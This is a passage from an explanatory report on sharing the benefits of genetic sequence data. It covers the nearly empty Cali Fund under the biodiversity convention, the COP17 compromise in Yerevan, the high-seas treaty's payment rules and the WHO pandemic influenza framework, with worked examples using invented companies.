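- take account of the rights of Indigenous peoples and local communities, including over their traditional knowledge.

The parties added that the proceeds should, in particular, support conservation and sustainable use, and benefit Indigenous peoples and local communities.

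The criterion of consistency with open access counts against charging for downloads. The parties also recognised that tracking all DSI was "not practical", which counts against requiring a contract for each sequence. That leaves payments based on something easier to observe, such as a company's sales or revenue.

In the compromise, developing countries got a fund and a collective statement that users should share the benefits of DSI, while industrialised states and scientists got the commitment to open data. The parties softened the wording on payment from benefits "shall be shared" in the draft to "should be shared" in the final decision. They also removed a sentence that described a purely bilateral approach as unlikely to meet the criteria, and left room for exceptions to the multilateral approach.

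Countries agreed on a fund without settling whether the CBD covers DSI. The decision records "divergent views" on that question, keeps "DSI" as a placeholder term, and leaves existing treaty rights and national ABS laws unchanged. Japan, which held that a sequence is not a genetic resource, and Malaysia, which held that it is, could both accept the fund because paying into it need not imply that either was right. However, a company might contribute to the fund and still face a demand from a country whose law covers the same sequence.

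The fund was also part of a larger bargain. Switzer and colleagues describe the decision as part of a package built around the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, a set of 23 targets for protecting nature. One target is to significantly increase the benefits from genetic resources and DSI by 2030. Health Policy Watch's *Biodiversity deal outlines an open access digital sequence information paradigm* notes that the deal also aimed to conserve at least 30% of the planet's land, fresh water and oceans. States could therefore weigh concessions on sequences against gains elsewhere in the deal.

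The parties had still not settled the hardest financial questions: who would pay, what would trigger a payment, how much it would be and how to divide the money. They gave those questions to a new working group, whose work led to Decision 16/2 and the Cali Fund in 2024. John and Chandrashekar report that people at the October 2026 conference in Yerevan were still asking how anyone could track the use of genetic information.

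## Why is the Cali Fund almost empty?

The Cali Fund began operating in February 2025 and collected $7,085 in its first 20 months. *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, names the three companies that paid. Two British firms, Prozomix and TierraViva AI, gave $5,000 and $1,000, and the Belgian firm E-BIOM gave $1,085. Two other companies had pledged another $3,571.

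The fund's designers had said it might raise $1 billion a year. One study for the negotiations gave a range of $5 million to $1 billion a year, and the low end is about 700 times what the fund has received. The Nagoya Protocol's bilateral contracts, despite their faults, have brought in roughly $6 million a year.

### Who should pay, and how much

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity set the rules for the benefit-sharing mechanism in Decision 16/2, which they adopted in Cali, Colombia, on 1 November 2024. The mechanism covers publicly available digital sequence information. It excludes data tied to a contract signed to get the original sample, unless the contract allows free release, and data already covered by another benefit-sharing treaty, unless that treaty's members choose to use the mechanism.

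For example, if the researcher who collected the hot-spring bacterium had promised its home country to keep the sequence private, that contract would apply instead of the mechanism. The mechanism probably covers most non-human sequences in GenBank, because the database doesn't accept restrictions on use.

A company's payment depends on its sector, its size, and whether it uses any of the covered DSI, but not on which sequences it uses or how many. This is called a decoupled payment, and it removes the need to trace individual sequences.

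The parties drew up an indicative list of sectors that may benefit from DSI: pharmaceuticals, food and health supplements, cosmetics, animal and plant breeding, biotechnology, laboratory equipment for sequencing, and information services related to DSI, including artificial intelligence. A company in one of these sectors owes nothing if it does not use DSI directly or indirectly, and the parties do not expect money from public databases, public research institutes or universities.

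The size test has three thresholds, based on three-year averages: $20 million in total assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. A company that exceeds at least two should pay 1% of its profits or 0.1% of its revenue. A biotechnology start-up with $500 million in the bank and nothing yet on sale exceeds only one, so the rate does not apply to it. Smaller users should contribute "according to their size", but the parties set no figure for them.

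Some invented companies show how the rates work.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Yearly profit | 1% of profit | 0.1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large drug maker | $10 billion | $1.5 billion | $15 million | $10 million |
| Seed company with thin margins | $2 billion | $60 million | $600,000 | $2 million |
| Young biotechnology firm with $100 million in assets | $80 million | None | Nothing | $80,000 |

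The two rates produce the same payment when profit is 10% of revenue. Companies with higher margins pay less at the revenue rate, and those with lower margins pay less at the profit rate. The parties didn't specify who chooses between the rates, so a company would presumably choose the cheaper one. The drug maker would then pay $10 million, about two-thirds of 1% of its profit. That payment alone would be twice the study's low estimate for the whole fund, and 100 such companies would bring in the full $1 billion.

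Companies don't have to pay into the fund. The parties wrote that companies "should" contribute and called the rates indicative. *Decisions On Climate-Biodiversity Alignment & Indigenous Rights Welcomed*, a reaction from the campaign coalition Climate Action Network, pointed out both weaknesses at the time. Earth Negotiations Bulletin also noted the decision's non-binding elements.

The CBD is an agreement between governments, so a company has a legal duty to pay only if its own government creates one. Replacing "should" with a stronger verb would therefore not have been enough by itself. Paragraph 13 of the decision matters more than that word, but it is just as weak, because in it the parties "invited" governments, including those outside the treaty, to take administrative, policy or legal measures that would encourage companies to contribute.

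The parties also asked database operators to tell users that if they make money from the data, they may have to share that money through the mechanism, and to require submitters to name the country of origin if they know it. Parties that fund or host a database should make sure operators do this, but governments that are not parties, including the United States, which hosts GenBank, are only "encouraged" to do so. None of these clauses requires users to register, so the fund has no list of the people who download sequences, and a company that doesn't disclose its use is unlikely to be reminded to pay.

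### What a certificate is worth

A company that contributes gets a receipt, which proves only that it paid. The certificate is more valuable. For each year that a company pays in line with the rules, the parties will consider it to have shared the monetary benefits of DSI fairly, and the certificate means it isn't expected to pay more that year for data within the mechanism.

This falls short of the exemption that companies wanted, because the parties adopted the whole mechanism "without prejudice" to national laws on ABS. Suppose the large drug maker pays its $10 million and receives a certificate. One of the sequences it used came from a Malaysian fungus, and Malaysia treats sequences as genetic resources. Under Decision 16/2, Malaysia can still apply its own law. The parties invited countries with such laws to align them with the mechanism, so that nobody has to share the same benefits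 twice, but a country can decline.

The certificate has other limits. It doesn't cover sequences under a separate contract, or physical samples, for which a company still needs a Nagoya permit and contract. It covers only monetary benefits, although the parties wrote that all users should also share non-monetary benefits where appropriate, such as helping other countries to produce and use sequence data. It lasts one year, so a company that sells a medicine for 15 years would need 15 certificates.

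### Where the money would go

At least half of the fund should support needs that Indigenous peoples and local communities identify themselves. The money can reach them either through their governments or directly through institutions they choose. This share is unusually large for an international fund, but the parties qualified it with "where appropriate" and made it subject to national circumstances and laws. A community on bad terms with its government could have trouble getting its part.

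The other main recipients are developing countries and countries moving to a market economy. They can spend the money on conservation, biodiversity research, and the skills and equipment to work with sequence data. Each country would name a national body, such as a biodiversity fund, to receive its allocation, meet international financial standards and report on the results. The United Nations' Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office administers the Cali Fund.

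The parties left the formula for dividing the money to their next conference. They suggested basing it on a country's biodiversity, its need for help, and the geographical origin of the sequences in the databases, but admitted that the origin data were incomplete.

They also decided that the fund would pay for running the mechanism. It can't do that with $7,085, so governments have had to help. Germany, Norway, the United Kingdom and the European Union have supported the work of setting it up, and Germany and South Africa each hosted a meeting of its steering committee.

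### Why companies haven't paid

The three contributors were probably too small for the standard rates to apply. If Prozomix's $5,000 was 0.1% of its revenue, its revenue was $5 million, a tenth of the sales threshold. A company at the thresholds for sales and profit would pay $50,000, seven times what all three gave in total. So the fund seems to have received nothing from the companies it was designed for.

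Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a think tank in Paris, told AFP that the mechanism still depends heavily on incentives and voluntary payments. Until the incentives are strong and similar across countries, a company can ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. Contributing gives a company no research advantage because the sequences stay free for everybody, so the large drug maker would spend $10 million and use the same databases as a rival that spent nothing.

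This free-rider problem explains why payments are low, but the competitive harm is easy to exaggerate. Giving up two-thirds of 1% of profit would not drive a drug company out of business. Large companies also spend money on good causes to help their reputation, so one might have expected a few to pay into the fund. None did, which suggests that something else is also deterring them.

Governments could end the free-riding by making every company pay. But Pakhi Das, a policy adviser at the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet, told AFP that no country has a law to encourage contributions or is discussing one. Governments face a free-rider problem too, because the first country to charge its drug and seed companies would put them at a slight disadvantage to companies elsewhere, including those in the United States.

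The lack of legislation best explains why the fund is almost empty, because companies routinely pay levies they dislike when the law requires it. With a law in place, their other complaints would lead to lobbying and lawsuits more than to non-payment. This is still a prediction, since no country has such a law to compare with the rest.

Developing countries can fairly reply to anyone who blames the idea of a common fund that the Cali Fund is voluntary. The African Group had proposed a 1% retail levy, which laws in developed countries would have made compulsory for sellers there. The voluntary fund was a compromise, and its results are poor evidence of what a compulsory one would raise.

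Companies also fear paying twice. According to AFP, one of their main concerns is whether national authorities will accept the fund's certificates. The text of the decision gives them reason to worry, as the Malaysian example shows. The risk has been small so far, since none of the countries with DSI measures in Bagley's 2020 survey reported any income from them. But companies also have to consider future claims, especially on a successful medicine.

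The countries with such laws have little reason to give them up before companies pay into the fund. India and Bahrain had already resisted this in Nairobi. A government that recognised the certificates now would be giving up a legal claim, even if one that has never produced money, in exchange for a share of $7,085. Companies, in turn, hesitate to pay until countries recognise the certificates.

Vishaish Uppal, a director at the conservation group WWF-India, said the main hurdle companies raise is whether there are safeguards on how the fund will use their money. They had some grounds for concern, because nearly two years after the Cali decision there was still no agreed formula for dividing the money. A company that paid in 2025 could not have told its shareholders which countries would benefit or when. But the decision already requires reports and financial standards, and it places the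 fund under a UN office that does this kind of work. Doubts about spending might explain a delay, but they are a weaker reason for refusing to pay at all. They also sound better in public than saying the company doesn't want to spend the money.

The drug industry disputes the premise of the fund. Guilherme Cintra of the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations told AFP that the mechanism overlaps with existing law and "relies on inaccurate assumptions about how data is used" to discover medicines. Cintra attributed the low participation to questions about the design and denied that it showed a lack of commitment to biodiversity.

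The industry has a point about how the payment works. Only a company that makes no use of DSI is exempt, so one that relied on sequences for a single medicine out of 50 should pay on the sales of all 50. The parties also never defined "indirect" use. Suppose a chemist designs an ordinary pill to block a human protein after a colleague compares the protein's gene with similar genes from mice and fish in a public database. It is hard to say whether the company used DSI to make the pill, and harder to say how much of the pill's value came from DSI.

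A company that believed DSI contributed to a tenth of its sales could have sent the fund a tenth of the suggested amount and explained why. No major company did. Companies might have worried that a partial payment would not earn them a certificate, or that paying anything would look like admitting that they owed it.

Landry warned against judging the mechanism by the sum collected so far, which is reasonable because the rates, certificates and formula are all unfinished. But the record is still some evidence about voluntary payment, since almost no companies contributed in 20 months, even though they had a suggested rate and an official account to pay into.

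### What ministers had to settle in Yerevan

The CBD's parties held their seventeenth conference, COP17, in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Under Decision 16/2, they were due to set the thresholds, rates and spending formula there. Third World Network had pointed out that they might also introduce different rates for companies of different sizes.

Negotiators could not settle everything, so the conference's president, Hambardzum Matevosyan, called ministers to an informal meeting on the afternoon of 28 October, which ministers from Zimbabwe and Norway helped to run. In the invitation, the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, Matevosyan asked whether the fund should start full operations now and face a review at the next conference, or wait until governments had refined the rules. He divided this question into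 decisions about money coming in and money going out.

The most valuable of these concerned the base for payments. Companies could keep calculating their contribution from total revenue or profit, or they could be allowed to count only the products that use DSI. If a tenth of the large drug maker's sales came from such products, its payment at the revenue rate would fall from $10 million to $1 million.

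Charging companies only on products that used sequence data would answer the industry's complaint about paying on unrelated sales, but it would bring back part of the tracing problem. Someone would have to decide which products had used any sequence data, though not which country the data came from. The evidence is in the company's own laboratory records, and the company saves money each time it leaves a product off the list. With a charge on total revenue, the fund can check the figure against published accounts.

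Developing countries faced a difficult choice. If companies paid either way, the product base would raise 90% less in this example, and the fund would need ten times as many contributors to collect the same amount. But large companies were not paying. A single payment of $1 million would be about 140 times everything the fund had collected, so a smaller charge that companies accept could easily raise more than a larger one they ignore. However, companies might still not pay even if governments lowered the charge.

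Ministers also had to consider whether the steering committee should issue certificates on an interim basis as soon as they were ready, or wait for the next conference to review them. Early certificates would give companies something in return for paying. But companies would receive them before countries had agreed on their legal effect, and if a national court later disregarded a certificate, it could do lasting damage to confidence in the fund.

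The last of these choices was whether governments would start spending by the experts' formula straight away or hold back all payments until they had improved it for COP18 in Quito, Ecuador, in 2028.

### The President's compromise

Matevosyan then had to turn these choices into a text that every party could accept. The President's draft decision, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's records, partly addresses each one. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that governments approved all the major texts at the closing session. The terms below come from the draft, and the final wording may differ.

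The draft reaffirms the indicative contribution rates of 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue and sends the study on rates to a later meeting of the CBD's implementation body. Under Decision 16/2, COP17 was supposed to establish the rates, so adopting the draft would postpone that step.

Charging by product would also be delayed. The President proposed commissioning a study of it and asking governments, companies and communities for their views, including on what "direct and indirect use" of DSI means. A new working group would then make recommendations to COP18. This preparation is sensible, but it gives hesitant companies a reason not to pay until 2028, when the bill might be a tenth as large.

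The draft goes further on certificates by letting the steering committee issue annual ones on a transitional basis, once it has done more work on their wording, scope and legal effect. Only companies that pay under the agreed terms would qualify, and others would get just a receipt. (The document had not been formally edited, and this clause refers to the paragraph after the one with the rates, probably by mistake.) Governments would report what they would need to do to recognise the certificates, including changing their laws. The draft does not oblige them to make those changes, and its preamble repeats that national ABS measures remain unaffected. A company worried about paying twice would therefore have no guarantee that a country would honour its certificate.

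The steering committee could pay out money before COP18 adopts a final formula, but only if the fund reaches $150 million, more than 20,000 times what it held in October 2026. Reaching that amount would take payments of $10 million each from 15 companies like the large drug maker, or $1 million each from 150 such companies if they counted only a tenth of their sales.

Some minimum is reasonable, because dividing a few thousand dollars among more than a hundred countries would cost more in administration than it delivered. But $150 million is far above the point where payments become worth making, and that threshold makes the spending problem worse. Companies say they want to know that the fund will use their money well, and the most convincing proof would be a project it had already paid for, but under the draft the first contributors would have to pay before any such project existed.

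If the fund reached $150 million, the interim formula would split it in half. One half would go to developing countries and countries moving to a market economy. Of that $75 million, $15 million would be shared equally, $7.5 million would favour countries with lower incomes, and $52.5 million would be divided according to a biodiversity index that the Global Environment Facility, an international fund financed by governments, already uses for its own grants. The other $75 million would support Indigenous peoples and local communities, including $7.5 million for those in developed countries.

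This calculation leaves out the origin of the sequences, although Decision 16/2 had included it as a possible criterion. A country whose microbes supplied the key data for ten medicines would receive no more than an equally poor and biodiverse country whose microbes nobody had studied. Leaving out origin makes the fund practical, because the origin data are too patchy to use for dividing the money. But it also takes the fund far from the original bargain of ABS, because no particular payment is linked to a particular resource. Companies pay because of their size and sector, and countries receive money because of their biodiversity and income.

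The President's text nevertheless stresses the "distinctive nature" of the Cali Fund as a benefit-sharing fund. The distinction between benefit-sharing and aid matters to developing countries because aid is a gift that donors can reduce. Carbon Brief reports that developed countries missed their target of providing at least $20 billion a year for nature by 2025, and that delegates in Yerevan complained of falling aid. A levy on companies could in principle keep raising money when government budgets shrink, but for now aid provides far more. The CBD Secretariat's closing press release lists nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding from other sources and does not mention the Cali Fund.

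COP18 has to review the whole mechanism, and the permission to spend early would expire when the conference ends. If the fund were still below $150 million in 2028, no community would have received anything from it after more than three years of operation.

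## How does the high-seas treaty share benefits from what no state owns?

The Nagoya Protocol works only when a genetic resource comes from a country's territory. No state has sovereign rights over life in the high seas or on the deep seabed beneath them. If the heat-tolerant bacterium had come from a volcanic vent in the mid-Atlantic instead of a hot spring on land, the detergent company would have had nobody to ask for consent or sign a contract with.

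These areas make up nearly two-thirds of the world's ocean, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* (2026). In theory anyone could collect there, but the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Overview of Elements* (2026) notes that only a few developed states have done so, because the equipment is so expensive. Running a deep-sea research ship costs $25,000 a day or more, according to *Form follows function* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2025).

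In June 2023, after almost 20 years of talks, governments adopted a treaty on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, usually called the BBNJ Agreement or the High Seas Treaty. It falls under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the 1982 treaty that sets out states' rights over the oceans. Part II of the new treaty covers marine genetic resources. Because there is no provider to negotiate with, it shares benefits through common rules and a common fund.

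### Common heritage or freedom of the seas

Two doctrines in the 1982 convention could apply to the vent bacterium. The common heritage of humankind covers the international seabed, where no state may claim the minerals and all of humanity should benefit from them. The freedom of the high seas covers the water above, where ships of any state may sail, fish and do research. The convention doesn't expressly mention marine biodiversity, so lawyers could argue for either doctrine.

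Developing countries, including the African, Caribbean and Pacific island groups, wanted the principle of common heritage to apply. Under that principle, the benefits already belong partly to everyone, so the detergent company can't decide for itself how much to share. Developed countries argued for freedom of the high seas, under which whoever collects the bacterium first may use it, and any sharing would be closer to development aid. The United States, Japan and South Korea were willing to share only non-monetary benefits, and only voluntarily.

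Both sides had a reasonable case. The freedom to collect is worth little to a country without a ship, and *Just and enduring benefit sharing* (Humphries, 2026) reports the argument that this freedom repeats a colonial pattern in which the strongest power takes what it likes and chooses whether to share. But most expeditions find nothing anyone can sell, and developed states feared that charges and paperwork would discourage research that is already slow and expensive.

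The negotiators included both freedom of the high seas and common heritage in Article 7, the treaty's list of guiding principles, which Humphries describes as a last-minute step to break the deadlock. The more specific articles in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2023) draw on both. People under any party's jurisdiction may collect resources without asking permission, much as freedom of the high seas would allow. Article 11 bars states from claiming sovereignty over the resources and describes research on them as "for the benefit of all humanity", and Article 14 requires fair sharing of the benefits. These provisions are closer to common heritage.

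This was enough to get a treaty, but Yu and colleagues doubt that it will be enough to implement it, because the parties still have to agree on detailed payment rules and each side can cite its own principle in those negotiations. Their doubt is well founded, although the parties could keep bargaining over amounts without agreeing on a principle.

The negotiators handled DSI more decisively by naming it alongside marine genetic resources in all the treaty's main duties, so nobody has to prove that a sequence counts as "material". Yu and colleagues call the treaty the first legally binding instrument to regulate DSI. The negotiators left DSI undefined, as the CBD's parties did.

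### From the ship to the database

Suppose a university in Germany, which is a party to the treaty, plans to sample the Atlantic vent in June 2028. Article 12 requires Germany to ensure that the university notifies the treaty's clearing-house, an open online platform, six months ahead or as early as possible. The notice covers the expedition's purpose, place, dates, ship, methods and sponsors, and includes a plan for managing the data. It must also list opportunities for scientists from other countries, especially developing ones, to take part, though an expedition with no spare berths could presumably state that it has none to offer.

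The notice needs no approval. The clearing-house automatically issues a standard identifier for the batch of samples. This identifier should stay attached to the samples and any sequences read from them.

By June 2029, a year after collection, the university has to report where the samples and sequences are or will be, and the latitude, longitude and depth they came from. If it starts research on a promising enzyme in January 2029, it has until January 2032 to deposit the sample and the sequence where the public can access them. Repositories may charge for reasonable costs, protect fragile samples and offer better terms to researchers from developing countries.

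If the detergent company later develops the enzyme, its government must ensure that the clearing-house is told where to find the resulting publications, patents and products. Once the enzyme is on the market, the information must also include sales figures, "if available". Databases under a party's jurisdiction must submit aggregate reports every two years on how much people have accessed material linked to the identifiers, but they needn't show which company downloaded what. This reporting duty applies to GenBank only if the United States joins the treaty.

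All this information goes to a 15-member access and benefit-sharing committee elected by the parties. The committee can recommend guidelines, payment rates and ways of sharing benefits, but the conference of the parties makes the decisions. A separate compliance committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", so a state that ignores the notices would face little more than questions.

Article 10 also covers new uses of old samples and sequences, unless a state opts out in writing when it signs or joins. Without this rule, companies could have worked for years from material already held in freezers and databases after decades of expeditions, without owing anything. A company in Germany that studies a vent microbe collected in 1998 would be covered if Germany has not opted out. But nobody issued identifiers in 1998, so the company's government would have to find out from its records where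 the microbe came from. Part II does not cover military activities or fish caught for food.

Yu and colleagues think the monitoring is too weak to support benefit-sharing. An early draft of the treaty would have made patent applicants disclose where their genetic material came from, but negotiators removed all the intellectual property clauses in 2022. Yu and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 90% of patent applications involving marine species don't disclose the origin. They add that many species live both in national waters and on the high seas, so examining an organism often won't show where it was collected. The identifier helps with new expeditions if people keep it attached to the sequences, though one batch could produce thousands of them, and it doesn't help when a patent applicant leaves it out.

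### Half of a budget contribution

These gaps matter less because the first payments don't depend on tracing anything. Article 14 requires each developed party to pay into a special fund every year. The payment equals 50% of the party's assessed contribution to the treaty's budget and is made on top of that contribution. It is mandatory for governments, whereas the Cali Fund relies on voluntary payments from companies.

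The table uses an invented budget of $10 million a year and invented shares of it.

| Party | Share of the budget | Budget contribution | Payment to the special fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developed state | 20% | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Small developed state | 2% | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Large developing state | 18% | $1,800,000 | Nothing |
| Small island developing state | 0.001% | $100 | Nothing |

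If developed parties together covered 60% of this budget, they would pay $6 million towards it and $3 million into the fund. Split equally among 60 developing parties, the $3 million would give each $50,000, enough to run a deep-sea research ship for two days. The actual fund would distribute money by need and can also take voluntary contributions, but the formula can never raise more than half of the budget.

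This is a decoupled payment, meaning that a state pays the same whether its companies sell a billion-dollar drug from a deep-sea sponge or nothing at all. Yu and colleagues point out that such a payment is a "benefit" of marine genetic resources only in a loose sense. It gives the fund a predictable income from the start and requires no checks on companies. But it also gives developed states a reason to keep the budget small, because every extra dollar they contribute to the budget adds 50 cents to what they owe the fund.

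Article 1, which sets out the treaty's definitions, does not define a "developed" party. China negotiates alongside the Group of 77 developing countries and would presumably not count itself as developed, even if it became one of the largest contributors to the budget.

The formula applies until the parties agree on something else. Their options include milestone payments as a product moves through development, a percentage of sales, and a periodic fee based on a state's overall activity. The Group of 77 and China proposed the periodic fee late in the talks, and nobody has yet decided which indicators would measure activity. If the parties can't reach consensus, three-quarters of those voting can adopt new rules, so 26 votes out of 100 could block them. A state can delay applying the new rules for up to four years, but has to keep paying under the old formula in the meantime.

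The switch has no deadline. The parties must review the monetary benefits for the first time by January 2031, but the temporary arrangement could continue.

Developing countries had wanted much more. A 2018 negotiating document included a 1% payment, and a 2022 draft would have charged 2% of product sales, rising in steps to 8%. For an enzyme with €10 million in annual sales, the yearly payment would have risen from €200,000 to €800,000. Yu and colleagues describe the final deal as a trade in which developed states accepted compulsory annual payments and developing states agreed to postpone the detailed rules.

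The trade was probably better for developing countries than it looks, at least for the first decade or so. According to figures Yu and colleagues collected, a marine drug takes 15 to 20 years to get from sample to sale and costs $800 million to $1 billion, and only about 0.001% of candidates reach human trials. A royalty on drugs from samples taken in 2026 might pay nothing until the 2040s. Enzymes, cosmetics and products from older samples can reach the market sooner, but half of even a modest budget is likely to arrive before any royalties.

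The longer term is less promising. Yu and colleagues note that the negotiators left open whether any payments beyond the annual contributions will be compulsory. If they become voluntary, developing countries will have given up a royalty in return for small annual contributions.

### The package

Benefit-sharing was one part of a larger deal. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026) traces this to 2011, when a UN working group agreed to negotiate four subjects together:

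- marine genetic resources, including benefit-sharing;
- protected areas and similar conservation tools;
- environmental impact assessments;
- training and the transfer of marine technology.

The Commonwealth Secretariat calls these issues "indivisible". A government that wants protected areas on the high seas has to accept the payments too.

Developing countries obtained the annual payments, public access to samples and sequences, and a binding text that covers DSI and mentions common heritage. They also obtained qualified duties on training and technology. Parties must ensure training "within their capabilities" and cooperate to achieve technology transfer, while another article calls for transfer on favourable but mutually agreed terms. Yu and colleagues complain that nobody can tell which technologies fall under the stronger duty to cooperate and which a company may sell on terms it accepts.

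Developed countries kept the freedom to collect without a permit and avoided a fixed royalty and a patent disclosure rule. Yu and colleagues argue that, in exchange for sharing benefits, developed countries can get developing countries' support for protected areas and impact assessments. The conference of the parties can now create protected areas on the high seas. Parties must assess activities that may have more than a minor or passing effect on the marine environment, although the state in charge of an activity still decides whether it goes ahead.

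Countries' positions did not always follow the two blocs. Small island states wanted strong conservation at least as much as many richer countries did. Brazil, the Caribbean states and the European Union all supported open access to stored samples and sequences, while the United States wanted to avoid the term "open access". These overlaps may have made the package easier to agree on, because some governments gained from several parts of it.

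### Before the first conference

The treaty came into force on 17 January 2026, after 60 ratifications. It reached 100 parties on 23 September, according to the High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). Germany, Canada and Australia were among those that joined that week. The first conference of the parties will meet in New York from 11 to 22 January 2027.

The treaty's benefit-sharing has no track record yet. The special fund isn't operating, and developed states can't calculate what they owe until the conference adopts a budget. The notification system has just begun, and by early December the United Nations had listed two notices of planned collection for 2026. Both have reference numbers marked "TEMP", presumably because the clearing-house is not yet in its final form.

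A preparatory commission drafted decisions for the conference. At its last session, in March and April 2026, governments agreed on how to develop a prototype of the clearing-house and on draft terms for working with the Global Environment Facility, which will supply another part of the treaty's funding. They also agreed to recommend a 35-member committee to write the special fund's founding document in time for the second conference. Some governments wanted to model the fund on one the Facility already runs, but others insisted on keeping it separate. If the conferences meet yearly at first, as the commission recommends, the fund is unlikely to make its first grant before 2028.

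The commission left disputed passages in the rules of procedure, the terms for the expert committees and the financial rules. The draft financial rules would keep each party's share of the budget between 0.001% and 22%. Payments into the fund depend on budget shares, so the 22% limit would also cap the largest developed state's payment at 11% of the budget. Palau, speaking for small island states, said that "progress was less than the moment demanded" and that many of the disagreements had nothing to do with the ocean.

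The conference must also decide where to base the secretariat. IDDRI (2026) lists Valparaíso in Chile, Brussels in Belgium and Xiamen in China as the candidates. Belgium and Chile merged their bids on 6 November. Their joint offer would put the secretariat in Valparaíso and the clearing-house infrastructure, on which the notification system depends, in Brussels. China Economic Net's *Splitting the BBNJ Secretariat falls short of the treaty's own tests* (2026) objects to the split, but the outlet belongs to the Chinese state, and China is the rival bidder.

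The Institute for Security Studies warns African governments that early decisions like these often have lasting effects even when they seem procedural. For example, a few lines about budget shares in the financial rules could determine the fund's income for years.

Humphries has a broader doubt, citing Morgera's conclusion that nobody has yet put benefit-sharing into practice satisfactorily. Humphries thinks the new treaty could do better if the parties build lasting ties between research institutions instead of regulating each sample and each researcher. This would suit a field in which a discovery may be used decades later and in another industry. But it would depend heavily on the goodwill of institutions in the countries that have the ships.

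Humphries warns that states able to work in the deep sea might also stay out of the treaty if the rules don't suit their interests. The latest ratifications make this less likely than it seemed when Humphries was writing, and China is also a party. But Russia, which took no part in the commission's decisions, called the treaty imbalanced, and American negotiators opposed sharing money from the start. A company based in a country outside the treaty could download an openly deposited sequence, develop a product from it and owe the fund nothing.

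## Do binding contracts for pathogens and crops work better?

A contract can bind a company even if its government has not joined any treaty. Flu laboratories and seed banks hold samples that companies want, and both ask recipients to accept a standard contract. The flu contracts have secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production for the World Health Organization (WHO). Seed banks have distributed millions of samples under their contracts, but the companies that use the samples have paid very little.

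### Indonesia stops sending viruses

For decades, national laboratories had sent flu viruses free to a WHO network, which used them to track the disease and passed suitable strains to vaccine makers. By 2007 the main worry was H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more people in Indonesia than anywhere else. Around the start of that year, Indonesia stopped sending samples after learning that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain.

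Nobody had asked Indonesia's permission, and it had no assurance that it could buy the vaccine. Siti Fadilah Supari, the health minister, argued that a country had sovereign rights over the viruses found on its territory, as it did over its plants under the Convention on Biological Diversity. WHO had supported her argument in its 2005 guidance by promising that the network would not pass viruses to outsiders without the consent of the country they came from.

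Other governments replied that withholding samples put everyone at risk, including Indonesians. Without recent viruses, scientists could miss a strain that had started to spread between people, and vaccine makers could prepare for the wrong one. That was true, but it didn't answer Indonesia's complaint that it was helping to make vaccines it might never receive.

Indonesia resumed some sharing later in 2007, and governments then negotiated for four years. During that time, the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic demonstrated the problem, since richer countries had ordered most of the early vaccine in advance. In May 2011 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework.

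### What a flu company signs

The framework is an Assembly resolution, not a treaty. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* limits it to H5N1 and other flu viruses that could cause a human pandemic, which excludes seasonal flu and all other diseases.

Any company, university or other body outside the laboratory network that receives one of these viruses has to sign a contract with WHO, called the Standard Material Transfer Agreement 2. WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* explains that a public online system records each transfer, and that the shipment includes a notice of the duty to sign. A recipient can therefore get a virus before signing. The recipient may normally pass it on only to others who have a contract with WHO, and disputes that the two sides can't settle go to binding arbitration.

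The model contract, which WHO put before the Assembly in 2011, contains a menu. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of these six options:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line;
- reserve at least 10% of that vaccine for WHO at affordable prices;
- donate an agreed number of antiviral treatments;
- reserve an agreed number of antiviral treatments at affordable prices;
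- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms;
- license it to them, or to WHO, without royalties.

WHO can accept between 5% and 20% of a company's production under each of the two vaccine options. Suppose a company chooses both options at 10% and makes 200 million doses in a pandemic. WHO would get 20 million doses free and could buy another 20 million at an affordable price. It would get these doses as they were produced, without waiting for the company to fill earlier orders.

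A test-kit maker needs to choose only one option from a similar list, and a university only has to consider contributing. Of 76 universities, research institutes and similar recipients that had signed, 29 offered contributions anyway, mostly training.

The framework also raises money. According to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*, the makers of flu vaccines, drugs and tests that use the laboratory network together pay $28 million a year. Negotiators set this figure at half of what the network cost to run in 2010. Companies pay because they use the network, even in a year when they receive no new pandemic virus, and the payment is separate from the options in the contract.

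### What the flu framework has secured

The flu companies had paid $350 million by the framework's fifteenth anniversary, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. That equals twelve and a half years of contributions at the full rate. At that rate, they pay over four times as much a year as governments have reported from all Nagoya contracts.

The money has supported 86 countries. Split equally, all of it would come to about $4 million per country over 15 years, but countries have received less than that on average because WHO also spends some at the regional and global levels. In *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, Huvos (2026) acknowledges that the funds are limited and can only supplement other sources. Countries have used them for laboratories, disease surveillance, drug regulation and pandemic planning.

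WHO has signed more than 100 contracts. Besides the 11% of vaccine production, they provide for up to five million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 test kits. The drugs would treat roughly one person in 1,600 worldwide, so they might protect health workers in the poorest countries but not much of the population. The vaccine commitment is more substantial. WHO says it is about four times the amount available in the H1N1 pandemic, presumably meaning the doses available to WHO.

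Manufacturers have not yet had to deliver any of these products, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011. The contracts bind manufacturers, but they don't stop a government from keeping the output of a factory on its territory. India held back exports of COVID-19 vaccine when its own cases surged in 2021, and countries counting on those doses had to wait. Huvos calls the framework the only functioning global ABS system for public health. That is fair with respect to the contracts signed and the money paid, but nobody yet knows how much vaccine would arrive in a pandemic.

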